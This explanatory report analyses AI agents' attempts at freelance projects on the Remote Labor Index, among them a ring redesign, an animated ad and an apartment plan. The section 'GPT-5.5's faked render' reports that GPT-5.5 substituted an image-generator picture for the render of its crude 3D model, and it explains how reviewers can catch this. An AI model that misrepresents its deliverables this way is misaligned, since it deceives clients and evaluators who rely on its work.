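CAIS names many programs that Fable 5 could use, but no image generator. GPT-5.5, which ran in a different scaffold, evidently had one, since it used one to fake a picture of a bathroom. Without a generator, Fable 5 would have had to make the Halloween ads by cutting out the recipe pictures and adding drawn decorations, either in an image editor such as GIMP or in code. That would keep the dishes unchanged and the lettering exact, but make a rich, painted-looking scene much harder to produce. An agent that is good at generating images may be poor at assembling them this way, or the reverse, so the logos and ads of 2025 are weak evidence about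 Fable 5's pictures.

The newer set-up gave Fable 5 up to a day per project and proper 3D and video programs, which could also have let it do kinds of work that agents could not do in 2025. But more time and software had little effect by themselves. Brand and Burnham report that the makers had already extended the time limit and installed more programs before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects. If the 38 include kinds of work that earlier agents never managed, the stronger model or the critic is probably the reason.

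The three deliverables shown come from 3D modeling, video and architecture, none of which appear in the 2025 examples. They are better than earlier attempts but still not good enough for a client. Three projects are too few to judge whole categories, though, and the 38 accepted projects may well include a simpler 3D model or a less demanding video.

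## The engagement ring

The client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut diamond in place of the emerald-cut one at its center. They asked for an updated 3D model and photorealistic renders in rose gold and yellow gold. A render is a picture made from a 3D model, so it should show the same ring as the model. The Center for AI Safety lists a single input file, an image with a photo of the original ring and a table of its specifications. With no 3D model to edit, an agent had to rebuild the whole ring from that image.

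Outlier's *You Already Built the Portfolio. Now Help Shape How AI Learns Craft* appears to include a fuller version of the same brief. It is a recruitment page for a Scale AI platform that licenses professionals' past work. The page doesn't mention the RLI, but its other two examples, an earbuds animation and an apartment with a bathroom, also match RLI projects. In this version, the client wants the weight, the setting and every other design element unchanged. The finished work includes front and side views in both golds and an animation of the ring rotating.

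Keeping the setting is the hard part, because prongs that fit an emerald-cut stone won't properly hold a marquise.

### Why a pointed stone needs different prongs

An emerald-cut diamond is a rectangle with its corners cut off. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA), which grades diamonds, classes it as a step cut because its facets run in rows parallel to the stone's edge. A marquise has two curved sides that meet in a point at each end. According to GIA's *How to Choose a Marquise Diamond*, the classic marquise is about twice as long as it is wide.

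Prongs are narrow metal supports, usually four to six, that rise from the ring and grip the edge of the stone. On an emerald cut, they often sit at the four corners. A marquise has no corners there, and its ends may reach well past the old prongs. For example, the emerald-cut stone in *Emerald Halo Wedding Engagement Ring 08*, a 3D model listed on the marketplace CGTrader, measures 8 by 6 mm. The marquise in *15 Steps to Success*, Revere's stone-setting guide in the jewelry trade magazine JCK, measures 12 by 6 mm. If a designer put that marquise in the first ring, each end would stick out 2 mm further than the emerald cut did.

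Those ends are the parts of a marquise most likely to chip. Diamond is very hard, but it splits fairly easily along certain planes in the crystal. GIA's *How to Protect Your Diamond Engagement Ring* explains that the sharp corners of a princess cut are vulnerable because they lie close to such a plane. Some cutters strengthen the tips of a marquise by arranging the facets differently, but the setting also has to protect them.

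The usual solution is a V-prong wrapped around the point at each end and four ordinary prongs along the sides. Gerry Lewy, a stone setter with more than 40 years' experience, writes in Ganoksin's *Marquise Diamond Setting* that the two points should never be exposed. But the metal must not press on them either. Revere has the setter carve a small recess inside the V, so that the prong holds the stone on both sides of the point without touching the point itself.

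The two kinds of prong also need different finishes. Revere files the tips of the side prongs into half-spheres and gives each V-prong two flat facets that meet in a crisp corner. Lewy also warns against smoothed-over corners. GIA's *Avoiding Stone Loss* lists rounded, polished prongs of consistent size as the standard for round diamonds. Rounded prongs are therefore normal only on the sides of a marquise, not at its points.

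### The four versions of the ring

CAIS shows a render and a picture of the 3D model from each of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the human professional. It comments only on Fable 5's version, which it calls much better than the work of previous AIs but still unprofessional on closer examination. It names one fault, a "low-effort rounded prong design".

The rings by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 almost certainly failed too, since CAIS ranks Fable 5's ring well above those of earlier models but still considers it inadequate. The Decoder also ranks Fable 5's ring above those of competing models and below the professional's. Neither source ranks GPT-5.5's ring against Opus 4.8's.

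"Much better" is relative to a low starting point. The 2025 agent that delivered pictures of two different rings was probably working on the same project. Fable 5 built a 3D model and rendered a ring with a recognizable design. The remaining fault is much smaller, and you need some knowledge of jewelry to see why it matters.

CAIS does not say which prongs are rounded or what is wrong with them. Round tips are correct on the side prongs of a marquise, so CAIS most likely means that Fable 5 also put round prongs at the diamond's points, where a jeweler would use V-prongs. That would be impractical as well as ugly, because a round prong covers little of the point and may press directly on it. The ring may instead have V-prongs with soft edges, which would look cheap but still protect the stone, or all the prongs may be crude. CAIS criticizes the design but does not claim that the diamond could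 chip or fall out.

CAIS doesn't assign the ring to any of the four kinds of failure from 2025 either, but "poor quality" fits best, because Fable 5 delivered both a model and a render, and CAIS mentions no damaged files or mismatch between the two. If the RLI brief included the client's instruction to keep the original setting, evaluators might also have objected that Fable 5 changed too much, but CAIS doesn't mention this.

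A checklist could easily have missed the problem. A ring with a marquise stone, versions in both golds and a 3D model would meet every item in CAIS's summary of the brief. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for individual projects before choosing to judge each project as a whole. They found that work, particularly design work, could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

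It is unknown whether newer models make better prongs, since Anthropic gives only an overall RLI score for Fable 5.2.

### How an agent builds a ring

CAIS has not described how Fable 5 made its ring, but the set-up allowed two methods. The agent could write code, since an OpenSCAD model is a program and Blender and FreeCAD accept scripts. It could also use screen control to operate Blender or FreeCAD as a person would. It could combine the two, for instance by building the ring with a script and adjusting the camera through screen control.

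A scripted version might go like this:

1. The agent reads the measurements from the client's table and enters them as numbers in the script.
2. It makes the band by moving a small cross-section around a circle the size of the finger.
3. It draws the outline of the stone and adds the facets above and below.
4. It places prongs around the stone and joins them to the band.
5. It gives the surfaces the optical properties of gold and diamond, sets up lights and a camera, and renders the picture.

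Much of this is easy to express in code. The outline of a marquise, for example, is roughly the overlap of two equal circles. For a 12 by 6 mm stone, the circles have a radius of 7.5 mm and their centers are 9 mm apart. The second gold also takes little extra work, because the agent only has to change the metal's color and render again.

The prongs are where a shortcut is most tempting. A round prong is a cylinder with half a sphere on top, and a script can copy it to six places around the stone in a few lines. A V-prong has to follow the two curves where they meet, and the angle between them depends on the proportions of the stone. With the two-circle outline, it is:

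angle at the point = 4 × arctan(width ÷ length)

The tips of the 12 by 6 mm stone have an angle of about 106°. GIA reports that most marquise diamonds sent to its laboratory are between 1.6 and 2.2 times as long as they are wide, which gives angles of about 128° to 98°. Besides matching the angle, a V-prong needs a recess for the tip and facets that slope like the top of the stone. An agent that uses six round prongs doesn't have to make any of these features, and the ring may still look fine from a normal viewing distance. CAIS doesn't explain what it means by "low-effort", but it could be referring to this.

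The worker-critic loop did not prevent the fault. CAIS's summary of the brief doesn't mention prongs, so a critic that compared the ring with the brief point by point might have found nothing missing. Catching the fault would have required knowledge of how jewelers set pointed stones. CAIS has not published the exchange, so the critic may also have flagged the prongs and the worker been unable to fix them before its budget ran out.

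### Why a good render can hide a poor model

A render shows the ring from one side, under lighting the designer chose. Bright reflections from polished gold and diamond make a picture attractive even if the shapes are crude. The software will also render a ring that could not exist in metal. A prong can pass through the diamond or stop just short of the band, and neither fault is visible from the right angle.

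These faults matter once someone makes the ring. *Le Ban Rose Gold Ring*, a page about a 3D-printed, gold-plated ring, describes a common process. A printer first makes the model in wax. The manufacturer then surrounds the wax with plaster, melts the wax out and pours metal into the space. The metal copies any mistakes in the 3D model.

Clients who plan to manufacture a ring may specify the geometry in detail. In the Freelancer job posting *Modern Platinum Engagement Ring*, the client wants walls at least 0.8 mm thick and no "naked edges", which are places where the model's surfaces don't join. A render could look perfect even if the model met neither requirement.

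Prongs also need spare metal, because the setter cuts a notch in each one for the edge of the stone. By GIA's benchmarks for round diamonds, the notch removes 40–50% of the prong's thickness, so a prong 1 mm thick has only 0.5 to 0.6 mm left there. A slim prong that looks good in a render may be too weak once it is notched. The notch must also fit the stone closely. GIA's *Setting a Pear-Shaped Center Stone in a Platinum Mounting*, which covers another pointed stone, warns that visible gaps will let the stone work loose over time.

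The prong that looks best in a picture may be wrong for production. In Revere's method, the side prongs start out too long, and the setter clips and files them after closing them over the stone. Long, unfinished prongs would look clumsy in an advertisement, so the designer of the CGTrader ring shortened the main stone's prong for the renders and kept a larger one in the downloadable files. Professionals can therefore have good reasons to let the render differ from the production model, as long as the customer gets a model that works.

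Neither version of the client's brief mentions manufacturing, and CAIS does not say that anyone tested whether Fable 5's ring could be cast. Evaluators could examine both the 3D model and the renders in their viewer, which Mazeika and colleagues illustrate with the ring project. They could see rounded prongs there without knowing anything about casting, so the ring could fail on its design alone.

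The amount of repair the ring would need depends on where the rounded prongs are. A setter can file the tip of a side prong into shape as part of normal work. A round post at the point of the diamond is a bigger problem because it lacks the metal for the two arms of a V-shaped prong, so the designer would have to build a new prong in the 3D model.

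## The video advertisement for a tree-care company

The client wanted an animated ad of about 60 seconds for "Skyline Tree Services" in flat design, a style of simple shapes and solid colors. The ad had to show the company's tree-care process and build trust in the brand. According to the Center for AI Safety, the client supplied only one file, VoiceOver.wav, a raw recording of the narration. Video and animation is the RLI's largest category, with 13% of the projects according to Neurohive, or about 31 of the 240.

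The recording sets the words and the length, but the agent decides everything on screen. It has to work out when each sentence starts, choose a scene to go with it, and design the characters, lettering and transitions. It also has to draw a logo or leave it out. The client for the Halloween ads typed out the text to display, but here the agent has to get the script from a sound file before it can plan anything.

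### How an agent can make a film by writing code

CAIS does not describe how Fable 5 made its ad. It refers to the work as vector graphics animation. Besides Inkscape and Kdenlive, the agents had ffmpeg, a program that converts and combines video and sound through typed commands. An agent could use these to make the film roughly as follows:

1. It runs speech-recognition software that transcribes the recording and notes the time of each word. CAIS names no such program, but its list of software is incomplete.
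2. It divides the narration into scenes and writes a shot list with a start time for each.
3. It draws the scenery and characters in code. A tree can be a brown rectangle under three green circles. A worker's arm has to be a separate shape if it is going to move.
4. It calculates the position of every shape in every frame and saves the frames as pictures. At 30 frames per second, a 60-second film needs 1,800 of them.
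5. It uses ffmpeg to turn the pictures into a video and add the voice-over.
6. It looks at sample frames, corrects the code and renders the film again.

The shot list matters a lot because the pictures have to fit a voice that the agent can't re-record. The instructions in *AdProducer* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make product ads, require a shot list with a cut time in thousandths of a second for every shot after the first, and a final shot of at least one second. Those ads are silent, though, so the cuts don't have to match speech.

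The pictures in a narrated film also need to match the narration. *WonderFlow* (2023), which examines how designers make narrated data videos, lists two tasks for this. Designers link each segment of narration to the objects it describes, and later check the finished animation against the audio. In the tree-care ad, for example, a stump should be on screen when the narrator mentions stump removal.

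An agent can catch some timing problems before it draws anything. The planning instructions in *DATAREEL* (2026), which uses AI to animate charts, include a time limit and a review of the plan. Correcting the time of a cut in the plan takes one edit and avoids rendering hundreds of frames again after the film is finished.

### Where errors can enter

CAIS has not linked any of the following faults to Fable 5's ad, but they are typical risks of this method.

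Movement looks stiff when an object starts at full speed, moves at a constant rate and stops dead. Animators avoid this with easing, which makes the object speed up at the start and slow down at the end. A common formula is:

share of the distance covered = 3u² − 2u³

Here u is the fraction of the time that has passed, from 0 to 1. If a truck crosses 800 pixels in one second, then after a quarter of a second it has moved 200 pixels at constant speed, but only 125 with easing. Easing takes one line of code. Making a person walk or use a saw convincingly is much harder, because the limbs have to move together and the body has to seem to have weight.

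The pictures can also fall out of sync with the narration. If an ad has eight 7.5-second scenes joined by seven half-second dissolves, each dissolve overlaps two scenes, so the film lasts 56.5 seconds instead of 60 and the last scene starts 3.5 seconds too early. A wrong frame rate can cause a larger error. ffmpeg plays a series of still pictures at 25 frames per second unless the agent sets another rate. At that rate, the 1,800 frames of the 60-second ad would last 72 seconds, and a scene planned for the 50-second mark would not appear until the narration had ended.

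Text drawn in code appears exactly as the agent typed it, so garbled letters are less of a risk than with an image generator. But speech recognition errors can end up in captions, and text can run off the screen, blend into the background or disappear before anyone can read it. *Co-Director* (2026), a paper on AI-generated video ads, instructs an automated critic to penalize three faults that a human client would probably dislike too: incorrect text, text-heavy sequences just before the logo, and a logo that appears abruptly as a static screen.

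Drift is the easiest of these problems for an agent to find, because it can compare the film's length with the recording's and the cut times with the transcript. Stiff movement is harder to find because CAIS's screen control works through screenshots, and a single screenshot can't show whether a movement is smooth. The worker or the critic would have to compare many frames in sequence, and might still not recognize an awkward walk.

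### Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues include a tree-care film by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among their examples of failed work. It appears to come from the same commission. Both summaries of the brief specify about 60 seconds of 2D flat design to accompany supplied audio, and two separate commissions this similar would be surprising in a set with about 31 video projects. Unlike the other summary, theirs calls the film an explainer, leaves out the company's name, and lists the subjects as trimming, pruning, stump removal and tree health. It also mentions bold typography, a natural palette, icons, subtle character animation and smooth, modern transitions. These differences probably come from the editing, since both versions are summaries.

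The paper prints frames from Gemini's film beside frames from the professional's, but it does not give the evaluators' reasons for rejecting Gemini's or explain how Gemini made it. The supplied video generator makes clips of about eight seconds, so if Gemini used it, a full-length ad would have required eight clips with the same characters and style.

Gemini's film may differ from those of 2026 partly because budgets were smaller in the first round, when the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate.

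### What improved in 2026, and what CAIS leaves open

CAIS shows three frames from each of the ads by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the professional, covering the introduction, a consultation with a customer and safety. It reports that newer models produce noticeably better visuals, smoother animation and smoother synchronization with the audio. Readers can judge the visual quality from the frames, but they have to rely on CAIS's description of the movement and timing. CAIS does not rank the three AI versions or mention Gemini's ad.

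Fable 5's ad was still not good enough for a client to accept as finished work. CAIS pointed to the prongs as a flaw in the ring, but it named no single defect in the ad, and there may not be one. Evaluators judge a deliverable as a whole, and a film can fail because the drawing, movement and pacing are all somewhat worse than the professional's. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University said in a Washington Post report reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2026), "Code is right or wrong, but visual design is very subjective." An agent can fix a program that crashes by reading the error message, but it gets no similar signal when an ad looks amateurish.

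CAIS doesn't give the verdicts on the ads by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If those ads failed too, as seems likely, this project added nothing to the automation rate of any of the four models, even though the films got visibly better. Fable 5 would have scored 39 of 240, or 16.25%, if evaluators had accepted its ad. Because the automation rate counts only accepted deliverables, a model can improve on dozens of projects without gaining a point, then gain many points at once when a further small improvement makes the work acceptable.

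Anthropic's later model, Fable 5.2, may be able to complete this project. Anthropic advertises it as able to make animations and educational videos with sound in code, which this job requires, but has not published a result for the tree-care ad.

### How the Elo score records a better failure

The RLI's Elo score can reflect such an improvement because it compares AI systems with each other. For each pair of deliverables, evaluators judge which is closer to acceptance and which has higher overall quality, and they can declare a tie on either question. The judgment about acceptance takes priority unless both deliverables have succeeded.

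Two evaluators judge each comparison, and a third breaks ties. In the 2025 round, each pair of systems met on at least 10 randomly chosen projects, and typically on about 25. A win counts as 1, an even result as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average gives the share of projects on which one system beats the other. A statistical method called a Bradley-Terry model then finds the set of scores that best fits all the pairs together, including the comparisons with human work. The scores have this meaning:

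chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The human professionals have a fixed score of 1,000.

In an invented example, evaluators compare Fable 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 projects, including the tree-care ad. Fable 5 wins 19, draws four and loses two, for an average of 84% when a draw counts as half a win. That result alone implies a lead of about 288 points. If the evaluators had called the two ads even, the average would have been 82% and the lead about 263 points. The better ad therefore adds roughly 25 points to Fable 5's lead, although both ads failed and neither raises the automation rate. In the real calculation, one project would usually matter less, because the statistical model fits the results of all the systems together.

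The published first-round scores are close together and far below the human level. The last column gives the formula's result for each system's lead over Gemini.

| System | Elo | Chance of beating Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 64% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 58% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 436 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | – |

The Elo score doesn't measure how much better one ad is than another on a single project, because a slightly better ad and a vastly better one both count as one win. A prettier ad may also get no credit if evaluators think it is no closer to acceptance than a plain one.

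Evaluators also agreed less often on Elo comparisons (56.9%) than on the automation rate (94.4%). Random answers would have agreed 33% of the time. Evaluators picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were about whether one deliverable was better or the two were even. Elo comparisons took 17.4 minutes on average, six minutes longer than a comparison with the human deliverable alone, because the evaluator had another set of files to inspect.

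Nobody appears to have published an RLI Elo score for Fable 5, and Scale AI's leaderboard lists only automation rates. Working backward from Fable 5's 15.8% rate gives an Elo of about 710, but this method is unreliable. It gives Manus about 364, well below its published score of 509, because published scores also take into account comparisons between AI systems. Only new pairwise judgments could show how much closer Fable 5 has come to the professionals' standard on the projects it still fails.

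Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists an Elo score of 1,932 for Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, a separate benchmark with its own scale. That score can't be carried over to the RLI, because there it would mean that Fable 5 beat the human professionals at odds of more than 200 to 1, and the model completed only 38 of the 240 projects.

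## The floor plan and bathroom design

The third Fable 5 deliverable on display is for an apartment. The client wanted a new bathroom design, several furniture layouts and a clean copy of the official floor plan. CAIS summarizes the brief in one sentence, but Mazeika and colleagues print a much fuller version under the title "Interior Design and Furniture Layout". The two versions almost certainly describe the same commission, because in both the agent works from site photos, measurements and a scanned cadastral plan (the official plan of a property), and the scan has the same file name.

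The one-sentence summary covers a floor plan, furniture layouts and bathroom renders, but leaves out the drawings an electrician or builder would need, which make up a good part of the job.

### What the client ordered

The client supplied 12 files: the cadastral plan, a larger view of the bathroom, a sheet of extra measurements and nine photos of the bathroom. The brief explains how to read the plan, which gives each room a number and an area in square meters. The plan shows the bathroom, a kitchen, a living room, a veranda, a hallway and three other rooms. The client also specified the position of the new wall-hung toilet.

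| Part of the job | Files to deliver | Minimum number |
|---|---|---|
| Three bathroom designs | Three renders of each, including one from above | 9 |
| | A material board for each, with the renders and samples of the finishes | 3 |
| | A picture of every wall finish | 3 |
| | The 3D model in its original format and in an exchange format that other programs can open | 2 |
| Six furniture layouts | A PDF plan of each, with furniture sizes and clearances in feet and inches | 6 |
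| | One CAD (technical drawing) file containing all six | 1 |
| Details of the chosen layout | Plans for the ceiling and lighting, the toilet installation, the electrical points and the floor finishes | 4 |
| Official plan | A trace to scale, as a CAD file and a PDF | 2 |

That makes at least 30 files, assuming each bathroom design has one wall finish of its own and all three share a model file. If each design has a separate model, the total is 34.

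Agents can do single jobs of this kind in professional software. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark for engineering work, an agent using AutoCAD drew 23 staggered holes at the required coordinates. In Blender, an agent calculated the soft shading of a scene and saved it in the file. Both results passed automatic checks. But each task required only one correct file, whereas the apartment project needs 30 files that describe the same rooms.

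### How one wrong measurement spreads

The cadastral plan is a scanned picture, so a program can't read lengths from it directly. The agent has to find a wall of known length, count the pixels along it and work out the plan's scale.

As an illustration, suppose that one bathroom wall is 2.10 m long and the agent misreads the figure as 2.40 m. It then uses that wall to set the scale of the whole apartment. Every length comes out too long by the same factor:

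2.40 ÷ 2.10 = 1.14

The agent then places a bed and a wardrobe, both at their true size, against opposite walls of a bedroom whose size is wrong.

| | In the apartment | On the agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the bedroom | 2.80 m (9 ft 2¼ in) | 3.20 m (10 ft 6 in) |
| Length of the bed | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| Depth of the wardrobe | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| Gap between them | 0.20 m (8 in) | 0.60 m (2 ft) |

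The plan shows a narrow but usable passage past the bed, although nobody could get through in the real room. The mistake carries over into all 13 drawing files, and into the bathroom model if the agent builds it from the same figure. Nothing looks wrong on the page because all the rooms are enlarged by the same proportion.

The agent could still catch this from the areas on the official plan. If the bedroom is 4.20 m long, its true area is 11.8 square meters, but on the agent's plan it would be 15.4, which is 31% larger.

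*Agent2BIM* (2026) found a similar problem when AI agents built digital models of existing rooms. Without true measurements, the agents' placement errors grew toward the far end of the room, which suggested that the overall scale and layout were wrong rather than just the positions of a few objects. With true measurements, these errors shrank sharply. Some agents also copied the floor from an earlier model unchanged, although it was only a rough drawing and extended beyond the walls. The agents working on the apartment did have measurements, but they still had to read them correctly and notice when two sources disagreed.

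Converting the units can also introduce errors. The official plan is metric, while the client wanted the furniture layouts and the toilet plan in feet and inches. The 2.10 m wall is 6.89 feet long, or about 6 ft 10.7 in. An agent that rounds this to 6.9 feet and writes "6 ft 9 in" has lost nearly two inches. In the brief, the client describes the dimensions as design intent and leaves the contractor to verify them on site, so an error of two inches would probably be acceptable, but a bedroom that is 40 cm too wide would not.

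AI models also struggle with doors and windows. *AECV-Bench* (2026) tested how well models understand architectural drawings. They scored up to 95% on reading text, but often counted the doors and windows correctly on only 40–55% of the floor plans. In this project, the client had to point out a door between the living room and the veranda and referred to the measurement sheet for it. An agent that overlooks this door may put a sofa in front of it.

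### Keeping the drawings in agreement

Even with the right measurements, the agent has to keep the drawings consistent as the design changes. If it moves the wardrobe in the chosen layout, it may cover a socket on the electrical plan. If it makes the casing behind the toilet deeper in the 3D model, it has to change the toilet plan too.

Architects and builders have the same problem. In *AEC-Bench*, Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) describe poor coordination as a frequent main cause of construction delays and cost overruns, and trace many of the delays to inconsistent drawings and documents. They planted errors in real construction drawings and had AI agents look for them. One task was to check whether the notes on a drawing described the parts they pointed to. The agents did almost perfectly when the text alone revealed the error, but scored only 5% when they had to follow lines by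 eye. The sample had only 12 drawings with errors, and the models were older than Fable 5. Still, the agents had looked at images of the drawings, so lack of access doesn't explain the failures.

*MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) later tested two of the models that CAIS had compared with Fable 5, using questions about figures from research papers on architecture and civil engineering. GPT-5.5 answered 51.7% correctly and Opus 4.8 51.1%, against 94.6% for human experts. More than a third of the failures came from combining pieces of evidence, which the apartment project also requires. But the test capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, while the agents on the Remote Labor Index had up to a day and could measure, draw and check again. The scores are therefore better evidence of how these models read technical figures at a glance than of what they can do with time and tools.

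One way to avoid contradictions is to store the design as numbers and produce every drawing from them. OpenAI's *Evaluating Grounded Spatial Reasoning with GPT-5.5* uses this method for furniture. The model records each piece's type, center, size and rotation, with lengths in inches and rotations in quarter turns. A program can then check the geometry, for example whether two pieces overlap. An image generator may afterwards turn the result into a picture, but only to help people review it, and the numbers remain the definitive version of the design. CAIS doesn't say whether any of its agents worked this way.

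### The four versions of the apartment

CAIS shows a dimensioned floor plan and a bathroom picture from each of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the human professional. It finds that the newer systems produce visibly more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models, and it ranks Fable 5 strongest of the three AI systems. A client would still not accept Fable 5's work as finished. CAIS gives no separate verdict on the other two, but they almost certainly failed too.

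The gain in accuracy matters because Mazeika and colleagues list floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches among the typical failures of 2025. But a plan more accurate than GPT-5.5's may still be wrong in places, and CAIS gives no measurements for any of the plans.

It also doesn't identify a particular fault in Fable 5's version, and the pictures show only a small part of what the client ordered. Fable 5 may have left out the electrical plan or produced six nearly identical furniture layouts. The bathroom may have looked dull beside the professional's. Any of these could have led evaluators to reject a deliverable that included a good floor plan.

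The evaluators also couldn't have checked everything. Under the 2025 limit of 20 minutes, an evaluator with 30 files from the agent and 30 from the professional would have 20 seconds per file. They would probably still catch the bedroom discrepancy in the illustration, since one plan shows 10 ft 6 in and the other 9 ft 2¼ in, but they could much more easily miss a socket behind a wardrobe.

### GPT-5.5's faked render

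GPT-5.5 is the only AI model for which CAIS shows two bathroom pictures side by side. The first is an attractive image of a finished bathroom, which GPT-5.5 made with an image generator and supplied in place of the render the client ordered. The second shows the 3D model GPT-5.5 delivered, which consists of crude, malformed shapes with no surface textures.

The Decoder also attributes the fake to GPT-5.5. CAIS doesn't accuse Fable 5 of faking anything.

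GPT-5.5 had an easy way to do this because it ran in Codex CLI. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes a built-in image generator that can also edit an image the user supplies. An agent could give it a site photo, or a screenshot of a poor 3D model, and ask for a stylish bathroom. CAIS doesn't say which generator GPT-5.5 used or what it started from.

It is also unclear whether GPT-5.5 meant to deceive anyone. CAIS's word "faked" fits the result, since a client would take the picture for a view of the model. But CAIS has not published the agent's log or any message that came with the files. GPT-5.5 may have disclosed the substitution, or treated a generated picture as an acceptable kind of render, though the work would be unusable for the client in either case.

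A generated picture was fine for the Halloween ads, where the picture was the product, but a bathroom render has to show what a builder can build in that particular room. An image generator may widen the room, move the window or put the toilet on the wrong wall, and the picture will look just as convincing. A client who later opened GPT-5.5's model to try a different tile would also find no tiles to change.

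### How a reviewer can discover the fake

CAIS says that catching the fake requires opening the 3D project and inspecting its geometry, and that an AI judge is likely to fail at this. Human evaluators can inspect the geometry in their web-based viewer. The viewer's list of formats includes FBX and OBJ, the two exchange formats the client named, but not Blender's own format, so evaluators would depend on the exchange file for a model made in Blender.

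A careful check might go like this:

1. The reviewer picks out a few distinctive things in the picture, such as a tap, a shelf or a window.
2. They open the 3D model and look for the same objects.
3. They turn the model until it matches the viewpoint of the picture. The corners of the room and the edges of the basin should then line up.
4. They compare the picture with the other views of the same design, including the one from above. A render program draws every view from the same objects, while an image generator may change the room from one picture to the next.

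With GPT-5.5's bathroom, the second step would probably have been enough. In other cases the reviewer has to be more careful, because a genuine model can also appear gray if it lost the link to its texture files during export, even though the original rendered well. The shapes are better evidence, since missing textures don't change the shape of a basin.

Evaluators already had reason to take the fourth step. Mazeika and colleagues report that the training materials warned evaluators about AI work in which rooms or objects differ from file to file. An evaluator who opened only one JPG would not have seen such differences.

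A render can match its 3D model and still show the apartment inaccurately. If an agent models a 2.10 m bathroom wall as 2.40 m, the render will contain the same error, and the reviewer will find it only by checking the client's measurements.

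## Music transcription, game testing and why short jobs can be the harder ones

Agents can fail on short jobs as well as on large ones like the apartment project, which required at least 30 matching files. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) named music transcription and playtesting a real-time game as two kinds of work that a skilled professional finishes quickly but that models of the time couldn't do. CAIS was describing models in general and shows no Fable 5 deliverable for either job, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from what the work demands and from tests of other models.

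### Turning a recording into sheet music

A transcriber listens to a recording and writes down the music, working out the pitch of every note, when it starts and ends, and which instrument plays it.

Notes played together are hard to separate because their frequencies overlap. When a pianist plays the A above middle C, the string vibrates 440 times a second but also produces fainter tones at about 880, 1,320 and so on. The A an octave higher has its main tone at 880, so the transcriber has to decide whether the pianist played only the lower note or both. In a band recording, several instruments overlap like this at once.

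Specialized programs can do part of the job. *Advancing Multi-Instrument Music Transcription* (2026) reports on a contest between such programs, in which a note counts as correct only if the instrument and pitch are right and the start is within 50 milliseconds. The score, called F1, penalizes both wrong and missing notes:

F1 = 2 × correct notes ÷ (2 × correct notes + wrong notes + missing notes)

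A program that gets two notes right and misses a third scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which looks respectable even though a musician would still have to find and restore one note in three.

Sheet music needs more than a correct list of notes. If notes start half a second apart, a program can write them as quarter notes at 120 beats per minute or as eighth notes at 60. Both versions sound identical when a computer plays them, but one may be much harder to read because it doesn't match how musicians count the piece. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) combined eight programs that extract notes with three that turn notes into a score. It compared the results with the originals both on the page and by ear, and found that the kind of score-writing program that does best on the page can differ from the kind that does best by ear. An agent that checks its transcription only by playing it back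 could therefore miss serious faults in the notation.

Piano music also needs two staves, usually one for each hand. According to *Statistical Models for Automatic Fingering-Annotated Piano Sheet Music Transcription* (2026), existing programs identify piano notes very accurately but produce only one stave or a MIDI file, which lists notes and their timing. Someone still has to divide the notes between the hands.

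CAIS gave its agents MuseScore for writing the score, but its list of software, which is incomplete, includes no transcription program. An agent might install one or write its own. It would then have to correct the program's mistakes, which is easier if it can hear the recording.

Language models are poor at analysing music from audio. *MuSP-Bench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and Miao, 2026) tested several models on 106 questions about recorded performances, such as how many low notes the pianist played short. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't accept audio, answered 66.0% correctly when given the notes as text. The best model using audio, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, answered 14.2% correctly. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 38.7% with text but 3.8% with audio, less than the 6.6% it scored when given only the composer and title.

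Muse Spark did much better with text, so its main difficulty seems to be identifying notes from audio rather than a lack of musical knowledge. Models can detect broader features in audio, and Qwen correctly answered 79.2% of a separate set of questions about key and style, but transcription requires the individual notes.

Even text isn't always easy for a model to use. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped by 24.4 percentage points when the text gave pitches as numbers instead of note names. MIDI files store pitches as numbers, so an agent that runs a transcription program may need to convert the program's output to note names before it can reason about it.

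*MuSP-Bench* is only indirect evidence about Fable 5 because it tests question answering rather than producing a finished score, and it includes no Claude model. Anthropic praised Fable 5's vision at launch but didn't mention audio input. If Fable 5 can't take audio, it would have to rely on a list of notes extracted by a program or on pictures of the sound, such as a chart of its frequencies over time.

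### Testing a game while it runs

A playtester plays a game, looks for faults and writes a report that lets the developers reproduce them. Mazeika and colleagues excluded Upwork's software testing category from the RLI, partly because such work often depends on a client's live services. But their instructions for classifying projects give testing a video game and writing a bug report as an example, so the benchmark may still include such a job.

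CAIS's screen control is badly suited to a game that keeps moving, because the agent sees nothing between one screenshot and the next. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) reports a median of 6.1 seconds per response for GPT-6.1 Sol, a later OpenAI model, at low reasoning effort. A game running at 60 frames per second shows about 366 frames in that time. If an enemy's bullet is 600 pixels away and moves at 200 pixels per second, it hits the player's ship after three seconds, so an agent that correctly decides to dodge may still press the key too late.

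Slow responses also interfere with the testing. If a character slips through a wall for a fifth of a second, the agent can miss it between two screenshots. An agent that keeps losing because it reacts too late may report that a fair level is too hard.

### Why Pokémon was easier

Anthropic reported that Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only raw screenshots, with no maps or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with additional tools. This is an advance in vision and long-term planning, but it doesn't contradict CAIS. Battles in *FireRed* are turn-based, so an agent can take ten seconds to pick an attack without penalty. Anthropic's other example, the card game *Slay the Spire*, is also turn-based.

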